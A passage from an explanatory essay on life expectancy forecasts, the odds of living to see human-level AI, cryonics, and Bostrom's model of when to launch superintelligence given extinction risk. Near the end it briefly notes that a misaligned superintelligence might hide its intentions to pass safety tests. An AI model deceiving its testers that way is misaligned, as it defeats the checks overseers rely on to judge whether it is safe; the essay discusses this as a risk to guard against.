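In the same survey, the median expert expected US period life expectancy, which was 79 in 2023, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

The first figure is close to what Hong Kong has already achieved, so reaching it requires little more than catching up. The second, the rapid-AI forecast, would be far beyond any country today, but it is still modest. It implies that US life expectancy will rise by 16 years in the 77 years after 2023, compared with 13 years in the 77 years before. By the eight-year rule, death rates would have to fall by three-quarters, or about 1.8% a year, compared with the 8.3% a year needed for escape velocity.

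The experts may be too cautious, as most forecasters have been about AI. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected faster gains. In *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019), their median date for the first country to reach a life expectancy of 100 was 2060 when last recorded in late 2024, with a 31% chance that it would happen after 2075 or never. This target is easier than it sounds because a small, rich country would be enough.

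The figure of 95 is also a median, so it barely reflects unlikely but extreme outcomes. An expert who saw a 30% chance that medicine would defeat ageing by 2100 could still answer 95. The forecast suggests that escape velocity is unlikely this century, but it does not show that the chance is close to zero.

Period life expectancy could also fail to show a late breakthrough, because it leaves out all progress after the year it measures. When medicine first reaches escape velocity, the official figure starts to rise by about a year each year. Suppose that US life expectancy is 85 in 2090 and medicine reaches escape velocity that year. The official figure for 2100 would be about 95, the same as the experts' forecast for rapid AI, although a 20-year-old alive then might live for centuries. The figure would also be 95 if life expectancy had risen slowly to that level over seventy years and then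 stopped rising.

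## What are the chances of living to see human-level AI?

If the LEAP experts' timeline is right and death rates stay as they are, an American who is 20 today has about a 71% chance of living to see human-level AI. The chance is 57% at age 40, 38% at 60 and 15% at 80. A timeline centred on 2030 gives much higher figures, including 62% at age 80. But people who live to see human-level AI may not benefit from it, because the AI could kill them or take decades to produce a treatment for ageing.

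### The calculation

A person's chance of living to see AGI depends on the full range of dates when it might arrive, so using their chance of surviving to the median date gives wrong answers. The LEAP experts' overall probability of AGI passes 50% in about 2057, when someone who is now 60 would be 91. That person has a 25% chance of living that long, but might also see AGI earlier, such as in 2035. For a 20-year-old, this method gives 94%, which is far too high because AGI might arrive in 2095 or never.

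A better method is to divide the future into periods, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in each period by the chance of being alive then, and add the results. Each row of the table below has a roughly 20% chance, according to the LEAP figures from the Forecasting Research Institute.

The chances of being alive come from *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), which gives the number of 100,000 newborns who would reach each age at 2024 death rates. 88,595 would reach 60, 73,584 would reach 73 and 47,121 would reach 84. Someone aged 60 in 2026 therefore has an 83% chance of being alive in 2039 and a 53% chance in 2050. The table averages the chance of being alive over each period, which assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year of that period.

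| Period | Chance that AGI arrives | Age of someone who is 60 in 2026 | Average chance of being alive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 60–73 | 92.6% | 18.5% |
| 2039–2050 | 20% | 73–84 | 69.9% | 14.0% |
| 2050–2065 | 20% | 84–99 | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| 2065–2100 | 20% | 99 and over | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Later or never | 20% | – | About 0% | About 0% |

The products add up to 37.5%, and about half of that comes from the next thirteen years.

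These are averages for the whole US population. Based on death rates by sex in the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, the chance of living to see AGI is 39% for a 60-year-old woman and 35% for a 60-year-old man. Ordinary medical progress would raise everyone's chances, but not by much for the young. On this timeline, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so even if no 20-year-old died before then, their chance of seeing it this century would rise by only nine percentage points.

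### Who gains from ten or twenty extra years?

The table shows how people's chances of living to see human-level AI would change if medicine delayed every death by exactly ten or twenty years, starting today. It uses LEAP's timeline and a much shorter one from Metaculus. In 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a "general AI system" a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 and 75% by October 2036. Their question differed from LEAP's, so the timelines aren't strictly comparable. The calculation completes the shorter timeline by spreading another 20% evenly up to 2060 and leaving 5% for later or never.

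| Age in 2026 | LEAP: no extra years | LEAP: 10 extra | LEAP: 20 extra | Metaculus: no extra years | Metaculus: 10 extra | Metaculus: 20 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 75% | 78% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| 40 | 57% | 65% | 72% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 60 | 38% | 51% | 61% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| 80 | 15% | 31% | 47% | 62% | 83% | 91% |

On LEAP's timeline, ten extra years of life add more than three times as much to an 80-year-old's chance of seeing AGI as to a 20-year-old's. An extra year helps you see AGI only if AGI arrives in that year. Most people who are now 80 will die within fifteen years, a period when AGI has a more than 1.5% chance of arriving each year. Most people who are now 20 will die after 2065, when the chance is only about 0.6% a year.

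Extra years of life matter less if AGI comes very soon, because most people will see it anyway. Even an 80-year-old has a 91% chance of living another two years. If AGI never comes, extra years can't help anyone see it, though they are still worth having.

The figures for 80-year-olds are optimistic, because no real treatment would delay every death by the same amount. A treatment that gave an 80-year-old the death rates of a 70-year-old would add 6.6 years on average and raise the chance of seeing AGI on LEAP's timeline to 26%, not 31%.

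The calculation also treats medicine and AI as independent. But slow AI progress would probably mean slower medical progress too, so people would be least likely to get extra years of life if human-level AI arrived late, which is when they would most need them to see it.

### Surviving AGI and waiting for a cure

A pseudonymous essay from 2023, *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, also known as "Immortality or death by AGI", goes further and models what happens after AGI arrives. Its author, who was born in 2001 and lives in the United States, simulated many possible futures and found these chances for someone like them:

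| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Die before AGI | 10% |
| Die from AGI | 35% |
| Survive AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
| Survive AGI, but die before the cure | 1% |
| Live to see ageing solved | 43% |

The simulation uses present death rates for American men until ageing is solved. It takes the date of AGI from Metaculus, where the median forecast was then 2034. The author estimates that the chance of surviving AGI is low if it arrives early and rises to 98% if it arrives late. If people survive, the author assumes an 80% chance that they eventually solve ageing, a figure chosen "without much thinking about it". The cure then takes five years on average.

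The 35% figure depends mostly on the author's pessimism about AI, which implies that someone alive when AGI arrives has a 39% chance of dying from it. When the author instead used a median AGI date of 2056 and a risk that falls from 15% in 2023 to 1% by 2060, most people had only a 1–4% chance of dying from AGI. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Replacing the 39% with 1% would raise the chance of living to see ageing solved from 43% to about 70%. But forecasters have little incentive to predict extinction, because nobody would be left to reward them for being right.

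The timeline is out of date. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) still had a median forecast of June 2033 in October 2025, but the median has since moved to 2030. With the newer timeline, someone born in 2001 has only about a 6% chance of dying before AGI. Their chance of dying from it would be higher than 35%, because the author assumes that AGI is more dangerous the sooner it comes. With LEAP's later timeline, about 32% of people born in 2001 would never see AGI, and those who did would face a lower risk from it.

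One commenter called the five-year wait for a cure "an extremely wild claim", because scientists have barely begun to slow ageing and experiments on it have to wait for people to age. Five years is very optimistic, but this matters much less for the essay's author than for older people. Someone who is 33 when AGI arrives has a 95% chance of living another twenty years. Someone who is 73 has an 87% chance of living another five years, but only a 21% chance of living another twenty. If the cure takes twenty years instead of five, most people now in their mid-sixties who live to see AGI in 2034 will die before the cure arrives.

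### Healthy living and Kurzweil's bridges

An online essay, *Prudential implications of the Most Important Century hypothesis*, argues that extra years of life are "immensely valuable" to anyone who expects humanity to achieve immortality, because they raise the chance of being alive when it happens. On LEAP's timeline, each extra year raises the chance of seeing AGI by about 0.6 percentage points for a 20-year-old, 0.9 for a 40-year-old, 1.5 for a 60-year-old and 1.6 for an 80-year-old. If better habits add three years to a 60-year-old's life, that person's chance of seeing AGI therefore rises by more than four points.

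The 2023 essay's guess is that healthy living and avoiding danger would add about one percentage point to the chance of living to see AGI, which seems about right for a young person. Only 2.5% of American 20-year-olds die before 40. If none did, their chance of seeing AGI would rise by about one and a half percentage points.

Young people can still gain a lot of life by avoiding accidents, because someone who dies at 25 loses more than fifty years. Arias and colleagues attribute 45% of the improvements behind the 2024 rise in US life expectancy to fewer deaths from unintentional injuries, and 9% to fewer deaths from heart disease. But avoiding accidents and quitting smoking make sense whether or not AGI is coming.

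Kurzweil has long argued that people should stay healthy so that they live to benefit from better medicine, a strategy he calls "a bridge to a bridge to a bridge". In a 2024 article, he described the later bridges. He expected AI-designed drugs to extend lives during the 2020s, and microscopic robots in the bloodstream to largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s. In the mid-2040s, he expected people to begin backing up their minds on computers.

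As with de Grey's escape velocity, the logic is sound, but each treatment has to arrive on time. A 70-year-old has a 76% chance of living ten more years but only a 33% chance of living twenty, so if the next bridge arrived in twenty years instead of ten, the chance of reaching it would fall by more than half.

Delays are likely, judging by Kurzweil's own record. At 56, he told the American Foundation for the Blind that "very powerful" biotechnology for staying healthy would be available in ten years. Twenty-two years later, nobody has a proven treatment that slows human ageing. Kurzweil is now 78, but his survival is weak evidence for his health programme, because 64% of American men aged 56 would live that long at present death rates. An average man of 78 has about a 29% chance of living to 2039 and a 6% chance of living to 2045. Kurzweil may well be healthier than average, but he probably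 needs at least one of his bridges to arrive roughly on schedule.

### Brain preservation

People who expect to die before AGI arrives could have their brains preserved. In cryonics, technicians cool a person's brain or whole body after legal death, using chemicals that make the water in it harden like glass instead of forming ice crystals. They then store it in liquid nitrogen in the hope that future doctors can repair and revive the person. Unlike healthy living, preservation could in principle help however late AGI arrives.

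Nobody has revived a person from cryonic preservation, and scientists disagree about whether it is possible. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, cite one team that claims progress in preserving the long-term memories of worms. They also point out that success depends on what counts as survival. If survival requires someone in the future to have your memories, cryonics has to preserve them. If keeping the same brain alive is enough, a revived patient with no memories might still be you.

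For cryonics to work, technicians have to reach you in time (say, a 50% chance) and preserve enough of your brain (20%), somebody has to keep it cold for long enough (50%), and people with AGI have to be able and willing to revive you (30%). These invented figures multiply to 1.5%. On LEAP's timeline, a 60-year-old has a 42% chance of missing an AGI that arrives before 2100, so cryonics would add 42% × 1.5%, or about 0.6 points, to their chance of seeing it. One extra year of ordinary life would add more than twice as much.

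If each of the four chances were 70%, though, they would multiply to 24%, and cryonics would add about ten percentage points. The case for cryonics therefore depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well, especially the chance that enough of the brain survives. Cryonics also has downsides, although supporters sometimes say that a dead person has nothing to lose. It costs money that people could spend while they are alive, and a revived person could wake up in a terrible situation with no way out.

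### Should a small chance of an enormous lifespan dominate?

Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that even a small chance of a very long life can matter more to you than your whole ordinary life. If people stopped ageing and kept the death rate of an American 30-year-old, about 0.13% a year, they would live another 770 years on average. This estimate doesn't include wars and other catastrophes.

Let q be the chance that a treatment stops a 30-year-old from ageing. If it works, the person can expect about 94 years of life in the next century and 676 years after that. If it fails, the person can expect 50 more years. More than half of all the expected years therefore come after the next century when:

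676q > 94q + 50(1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above about 8%. Some experts would give a lower figure, but 8% is plausible for someone who is 30 today.

At the same death rate of 0.13% a year, the chance of living 1,000 years is only 27%. The 2023 essay estimates that someone born in 1990 has a 24% chance of living that long, by multiplying a 40% chance of being able to live indefinitely by a 60% chance of wanting to. This estimate leaves out deaths from accidents and illness, which would reduce it to about 6% at that rate.

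Even if most of your expected life lies after 2126, that changes little about what you should do now, because you can put off nearly all plans for the year 2300 until a treatment exists. The main exception is avoiding death in the meantime, because if you die, you lose the later years too. The table shows how much expected life a 30-year-old loses by taking a one-in-a-million risk of dying today.

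| What the person expects | Expected years left | Expected loss from the risk |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary life | 50 | 26 minutes |
| A 10% chance of 770 years | 122 | 64 minutes |
| A 0.1% chance of a million years | About 1,050 | 9 hours |
| A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion years | About 1 million | 1 year |

The second row is a reasonable argument for being more careful. The last row implies that crossing a road to meet a friend is foolish, yet it has the lowest probability of the four, which suggests that something is wrong.

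One way to avoid this conclusion is to discount the future. At 3% a year, a steady 50-year life is worth 26 years of life today, 770 expected years are worth 32, and a trillion years are worth only 33. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion years is then worth about 17 minutes. However, many philosophers think it is irrational to care less about a year merely because it comes later, since pain in 2090 will hurt as much as pain today.

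A better reason to discount future years is that you might gradually become somebody else. Suppose each year you keep a fraction w of your psychological connection to the year before, and you care about your future self in proportion to what remains. An endless life is then worth w/(1 − w) years, which is 99 years if you keep 99%. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that you would have to keep 99.9999% a year for the years after the first century to matter 10,000 times as much as the first century. Nobody remembers that well, and someone who lived a million years would probably want to forget some things to make room for others.

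They think copying could overcome this limit. If computers could run a copy of your mind, they could run many, and the number might grow faster than your connection to each one fades. This matters only if more copies make your future better for you. To argue that they do, Gustafsson and Kosonen start with one copy that lives happily for four years. Adding a second copy that lives happily for one year doesn't seem to make your future worse. Giving both copies three years seems better still, since they get six years in total instead of five. So two copies with three years each must be better for you than one copy with four.

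Someone who wants to live a long time can reasonably reject the last step, because neither copy lives as long as the original would have. The argument also assumes that uploading is possible and that the copies would be conscious. Metaculus forecasters give only a 4.5% chance that anyone will have uploaded a human mind within five years of AGI.

The strongest objection is that this reasoning relies on tiny probabilities. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that it may look fanatical, but reply that people who don't maximise expected value are open to "money pumps", series of trades that each look attractive but together leave them worse off. That is a real drawback of ignoring small probabilities, but it doesn't help anyone estimate them. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of living for a trillion years from a one-in-a-trillion chance, yet the choice between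 them changes the expected value a millionfold. Staying at home to avoid accidents might also reduce the chance of a very long life, for example by making you lonely and unhealthy, and nobody can compare such tiny effects.

None of this undermines the modest version of the argument. A 30-year-old who sees a 10% chance of living another 770 years and doesn't discount those years should value safety about two and a half times as much as someone who expects an ordinary life. That could justify paying more for a safer car, but not giving up driving.

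## Would longer lives make human-level AI come sooner or later?

Longer lives would probably shift the date of human-level AI by a few years at most, and the direction depends on when it would otherwise arrive. If it would arrive before about 2040, the hope of a longer life could delay it slightly by changing people's decisions before anyone lives longer. If it would arrive late in the century, longer careers could bring it forward by a year or more, but a long pause in AI development could cancel the gain.

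### The patience argument

Some people want AI soon because they are afraid of ageing. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) argues that hopelessness about ageing makes people accept more risk from AI, and that credible medical progress would make them accept less. Wood often hears people say that superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but that ageing certainly will if AI doesn't stop it. They may also think that each day of delay means about 100,000 more deaths. They believe ordinary medicine has failed, because nobody has reached 120 this century and the best treatment for normal middle-aged mice is still to feed them less, which scientists have known about since the 1930s.

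If medicine made real progress without superintelligence, these people would lose their main reason to hurry. Wood is the part-time director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which hopes to show such progress by at least doubling the remaining lifespan of ordinary mice treated at 18 months, when they usually have about a year left. Its first experiment combined four treatments, whose benefits added up but fell short of the target. A second experiment, now in a pilot phase, combines eight. Wood hopes for success by the end of 2030, more likely in a later experiment than in this one.

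Longer lives would also make people more likely to survive a wait for AI and give them more to lose in a disaster. At present death rates, a 70-year-old has a 24% chance of dying during a ten-year wait. If medicine halved those rates, the chance would fall to 13%, and that person would have five or six more years of life to lose if the AI turned out to be deadly.

The argument applies only to people who take the dangers of AI seriously, are counting on AI to save them, and have some influence over how fast it develops. Someone who thinks AI is safe has no reason to slow down, however long they expect to live. Wood accepts that profit, geopolitics and prestige also drive the haste. Wood is also asking readers to fund the mouse experiments, which is a reason to check whether the hope of being saved by AI is as common a motive as Wood assumes.

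### Is fear of ageing driving AI development?

People in AI do talk about defeating death. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke in November 2026 of death "becoming a choice", though his job gives him a reason to promise a lot (TechSpot, *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice*, 2026). The online magazine Merion West quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos as saying that AI will make us immortal, so 5 million people die for each month of delay. That is roughly the number who die each month from all causes, including accidents and childhood infections, while ageing accounts for about 3 million by Wood's figure.

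Sam Altman has also spent a lot of his own money on longevity. MIT Technology Review's *Sam Altman invested $180 million into a company trying to delay death* (2023) revealed that he provided all $180 million of the initial funding for Retro Biosciences, a company that wants to add ten years to the human lifespan. He says he emptied his bank account to fund longer life and limitless energy, according to Fight Aging!'s *Background on the Funding of Retro Biosciences* (2023). Tech Edition's *Retro Biosciences, backed by Sam Altman, aims for US$1 billion* reports that he has since backed the company's attempt to raise $1 billion.

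These investments show that Altman cares about living longer, but not that this is why he builds AI. Someone who thought only AI could defeat ageing probably wouldn't have put so much money into a biotechnology company. Altman also has little personal reason to rush. He is 41, and an average American man of that age has about a 4% chance of dying within ten years. Most other heads of leading AI companies are in their forties or fifties, so a delay of a few years would barely reduce their chances of living to see human-level AI.

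Expecting a long life doesn't always make people cautious, either. Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who takes 30 pills a day and plans to live forever, has as much to lose as anyone. But in an interview covered in *Longevity meets AI* (Fried and Mills, 2026), he declined to say whether AI was leading to utopia or extinction, and called this the most exciting time ever to be alive. He hopes that if he lives another thirty years, he will see AI cure his autoimmune disease or slow his ageing.

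Hope of a cure could even make people more reckless. TechSpot reports a claim by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, that many AI researchers have taken up smoking because they are sure AI will cure cancer. This is second-hand gossip, but if it is true, the expectation of a cure has changed behaviour long before any cure exists, and in the opposite direction from the one Wood predicts. Medical success might also increase demand for AI. Wood wants researchers to analyse the mouse data with today's AI systems, and if that led to a treatment that gave people ten more years, many of them would probably want more powerful AI sooner.

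Nobody seems to have surveyed AI developers about whether ageing is why they are in a hurry, or run an experiment to test whether the prospect of a longer life would make them more patient about AI. Researchers could run such an experiment cheaply by giving half of a group of developers a convincing report that medicine will soon add twenty years to life without help from advanced AI, then asking the whole group how long a pause in AI development they would support. For now, the evidence for the patience argument is mostly anecdotal.

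### Longer careers

A successful mouse experiment in 2030 could change how politicians vote in 2031. Longer careers take much longer to have an effect, because people who will work until 75 must first reach the usual retirement age.

Few researchers die before they retire, which weakens the usual argument that longer lives would bring AI sooner by giving people more time to do research. At 2024 death rates, about 11% of Americans die before 60, and scientists are probably healthier than average. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) identified 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States. Only 452 of them died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. Even if nobody died between 25 and 65, the research workforce would be only about 5% larger.

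Later retirement would add researchers, at least in an old field. If people worked from 25 to 75 instead of 25 to 65, a field that recruited the same number of people every year would eventually grow by 25%. A field that has been expanding would gain much less, because few of its members are close to retirement.

| Annual growth in the number of new researchers | Extra researchers if people retire at 75 instead of 65 |
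|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 1% |

AI research has been growing very fast, so it belongs near the bottom of the table or below it. Even the 25% increase in the top row would take ten years to build up, as people who would have retired each year kept working. Leading AI companies have grown their staff about 2.5-fold a year, a rate that adds 25% in three months.

By mid-century, AI research could be an older field with slower recruitment, and later retirement would matter more. Suppose that human-level AI would otherwise arrive in 2080, and that a treatment in 2035 lets everyone work for ten more years. Tadepalli's formula for software progress implies that a workforce 25% larger makes progress about 13% faster. Human-level AI would then arrive in about 2076, or in about 2079 if the workforce were only 6% larger. Even these gains may be too large, because AI will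 probably be doing much of the research long before 2080, and the number of AI researchers depends on chips.

### Population, savings and investment

More than 60 million people die each year, so if nobody died from now on, the world would have about 1.5 billion more people by 2050, equal to 18% of today's population. No treatment could do that, since it would have to work against every cause of death and reach everyone at once. Most of the extra people would be old, and very few would work on AI. The number of births might fall too, as it did when von Foerster's population curve failed.

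Longer lives might also make people save more, which would make it cheaper to borrow money for data centres and power stations. But this depends on when they retire. Someone who works for 40 years and is retired for 20 has to save a third of their income to keep the same standard of living throughout (ignoring interest and state pensions). If they live 20 years longer and retire at the same age, they have to save half. If they work for all of those extra years, they have to save only a quarter. A treatment that kept people fit to work could therefore reduce saving.

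People who expect to live longer can wait longer for an investment to pay off, but this would make little difference to AI because most of the money comes from companies and funds that already outlive their managers. Even for individuals, the risk of death has only a small effect on the return they want. A 60-year-old American has about a 1% chance of dying this year, so removing that risk might lower the return they want on a risky investment from, say, 10% to about 9%.

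### What happens when leading scientists die

Longer lives could also slow research by keeping old leaders in charge. The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die. To test this, Azoulay and colleagues compared what happened in small fields of biomedical research after the deaths of 452 elite scientists with what happened in similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

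After a scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the scientist's field, while others published 8.6% more. After five years, the rise fully made up for the fall. Most of the new papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the field before, and they drew on newer ideas. They were also unusually influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed.

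The dead scientists had rarely kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review applications for federal grants, and only three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own field.

This is good evidence that Planck was partly right about biomedicine, but it gives little reason to expect longer lives to delay AI. The newcomers did not publish more papers overall, because they wrote fewer in their previous fields. The effect also came mostly from the deaths of relatively young scientists. It was small and uncertain when older scientists died, and treatments for ageing would mostly postpone those deaths. Such deaths are also rare, at about sixteen a year among nearly 13,000 scientists.

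Azoulay and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to industrial research, where the market guides the choice of methods. In AI, companies have strong reasons to drop an approach as soon as a rival finds a better one. Several adopted reasoning training within about a year of OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the change did not depend on leading researchers dying. The risk of stagnation would be greater if progress slowed and a few long-lived founders controlled most of the chips.

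### Rivalry

Even if fear of ageing is a common motive, removing it might not slow anyone down. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its competitors, however long its leader expects to live. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. If every company worked that way, its leader's patience would matter a great deal.

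Suppose five companies lead the field, none will pause unless all do, and each has a 30% chance of being willing to pause. If they decide independently, the chance that all five are willing is about 0.2%. If better medicine raised each company's chance to 50%, the chance for all five would rise only to about 3%. These numbers are invented and somewhat too pessimistic, because one company's willingness can persuade another. But the example shows that even a large change in attitudes can have little effect when everyone has to agree.

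Longer lives would do even less to weaken competition between countries. A government that fears a rival's military AI has the same reason to race whether its leaders expect to live to 80 or 150. Leaders who expect to live to 150 might race harder, because they would live with a defeat for longer.

Patience could matter more if governments were already negotiating a binding pause. Older voters would lose the most from a pause, but they would have less reason to oppose it if medicine were improving anyway. Governments could also exempt medical AI, which would make the pause more popular but harder to enforce, since medical and general AI use the same chips and many of the same methods.

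### Early and late arrival

If human-level AI arrives around 2030, in line with the Metaculus median, longer lives will have almost no effect on the date. There won't be time for careers to lengthen, and even the mouse result Wood hopes for would come too late to change many decisions. If AI arrives in the late 2030s, such a result could delay it a little. For example, if it made a two-year pause five percentage points more likely, the average delay would be about five weeks.

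If human-level AI would otherwise arrive around 2080, longer careers might bring it forward by one to four years on the assumptions above. Patience would cancel out that gain if it made a ten-year pause 10 to 40 percentage points more likely. An increase of 10 points seems possible if medicine has clearly begun to slow ageing by then, but 40 seems unlikely while companies and countries are still racing each other. The two effects could roughly cancel out, and nobody has good enough evidence to say which would be larger.

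## How does the prospect of longer life change the AI risk worth taking?

In a model Nick Bostrom published in 2026, people alive today could rationally accept a large risk of extinction to develop AI that could let them live for centuries, if only their interests count. This conclusion usually doesn't hold if future generations count too. In the same model, longer lives from ordinary medicine reduce the risk worth taking, because people in less danger of dying soon can wait longer for safer AI.

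### Now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player can stay safe by putting down the gun.

Bostrom's analysis takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, or a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Whether medicine could do this is very uncertain. He also assumes that if the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is p, launching gives people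 an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever p is below 97%.

If success added only 20 years, people would get (1 − p) × 60 years on average, and the limit would be 33%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, this limit would rise to 67% and the earlier one to 98.6%.

At a risk of 97%, people would gain two years of life on average, but 97 times out of 100 everyone would die immediately. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, under the model, it would be just as good to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise. That is fair, but it means we can't decide what to do based on life expectancy alone.

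### How long to wait

Waiting to launch AI can make it safer, but some people will die in the meantime. Suppose AI launched today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and people could expect to live 1,400 years if the launch went well. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 45%, which adds 70 years to life expectancy (5% of 1,400). In Bostrom's model, a person with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have given them 700 years on average. That is an expected loss of 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better. Each further year of waiting reduces the risk by less and loses more expected years of life, until the gain and the loss are equal.

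To find that point, let m₀ be the mortality hazard before the launch, m₁ the hazard after a successful one, and s the rate at which the risk falls. A successful launch gives each survivor 1/m₁ years. Someone who waits gets to live through the waiting time, at a rate of one year per year, and also gains from the falling risk. Against this, they may die before the launch. The two sides balance when:

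1 + s·p/m₁ = m₀·(1 − p)/m₁

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and s = 0.105 (the continuous equivalent of 10% a year), the formula gives a maximum risk worth taking of 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine years to fall to that level. If safety research achieves nothing, s is zero and the formula gives 97% again.

| Risk if launched today | Wait if risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
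|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the bottom-left cell, which a commenter identified as a mistake.)

A long wait is unnecessary when safety research is fast, and waiting for very slow research is worthwhile only if the risk is extremely high.

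These waits are probably too short even by Bostrom's own standard, because his model has 2.5% of people dying every year. In reality, 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Most people are still far from the ages at which death is common, so a few years of waiting cost much less than the model implies. With 0.75% in place of 2.5%, the formula says to launch at a risk of 6%, after about 20 years instead of nine. (The true figure is slightly lower, because the people alive today will face higher death rates as they age.)

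In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. About that many people die from all causes every seven weeks. So even if AI would end all other deaths the moment it arrived, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the extinction risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

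### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications, starting with how much people value later years. If people care 3% less about each successive year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth 18. Such people have much less to gain from a launch, so they should wait longer.

If life after the launch would be twice as good, they should wait less, because they would want the better years to start sooner. But this effect has a limit. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they should wait three and a half years even if life after the launch would be infinitely good, because a failed launch would deprive them of that life.

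The third complication is that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a parameter, γ, which he sets at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. At that value, doubling a person's remaining life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Wait if a 50% risk falls 10% a year | Wait if an 80% risk falls 1% a year |
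|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| People are averse to risk (γ = 0.26) | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

These assumptions change the answer by only a few years when safety research makes good progress, but they can change it by decades when progress is slow.

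γ deserves more attention than it gets, because the acceptable risk depends heavily on it. With a γ of 0.26, a person would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining years, which many people would surely refuse. Someone who would accept no more than a 7% risk for the same gain has a γ of about 0.9. In the now-or-never model without discounting, a γ of 0.26 lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 97% to 93%, but a γ of 0.9 lowers it to 30%.

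### Pausing once AGI exists

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers could study the real system and get its help. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

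In this scenario, the best pause is about four months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when one of the assumed stages ends, so the recommended lengths mostly reflect Bostrom's guesses about how long rapid safety progress would last.

Bostrom also considers what to do if developers could choose when AGI arrives. He sums up his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI would normally take ten years and the initial risk is 20%, the best strategy in his model is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it.

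That advice depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first, built into the model, is that hurrying does harm only by leaving less time for safety research, but a rushed project could also make more mistakes or provoke rivals into rushing too. The second is that developers would stop just when launching was most tempting. Bostrom warns that trying to impose a pause could push AI development into military projects or lead to a permanent ban. He prefers that a leading company use its lead over competitors for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when they catch up. But he says it is currently unclear who is ahead and any lead is only a few months, so the pause would be short.

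Another version of the model includes safety tests. Nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time research cuts the risk by a fifth, developers run a test that the AI fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster safety progress, testing shortens the pause by two years, because developers no longer have to wait as a precaution when the AI keeps passing.

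The benefits are small partly because the tests are weak. An AI with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Real tests could be even weaker, because a misaligned superintelligence may hide its intentions, as the mathematician Olle Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* Developers would then learn very little from its passing a test.

### If medicine lowers death rates first

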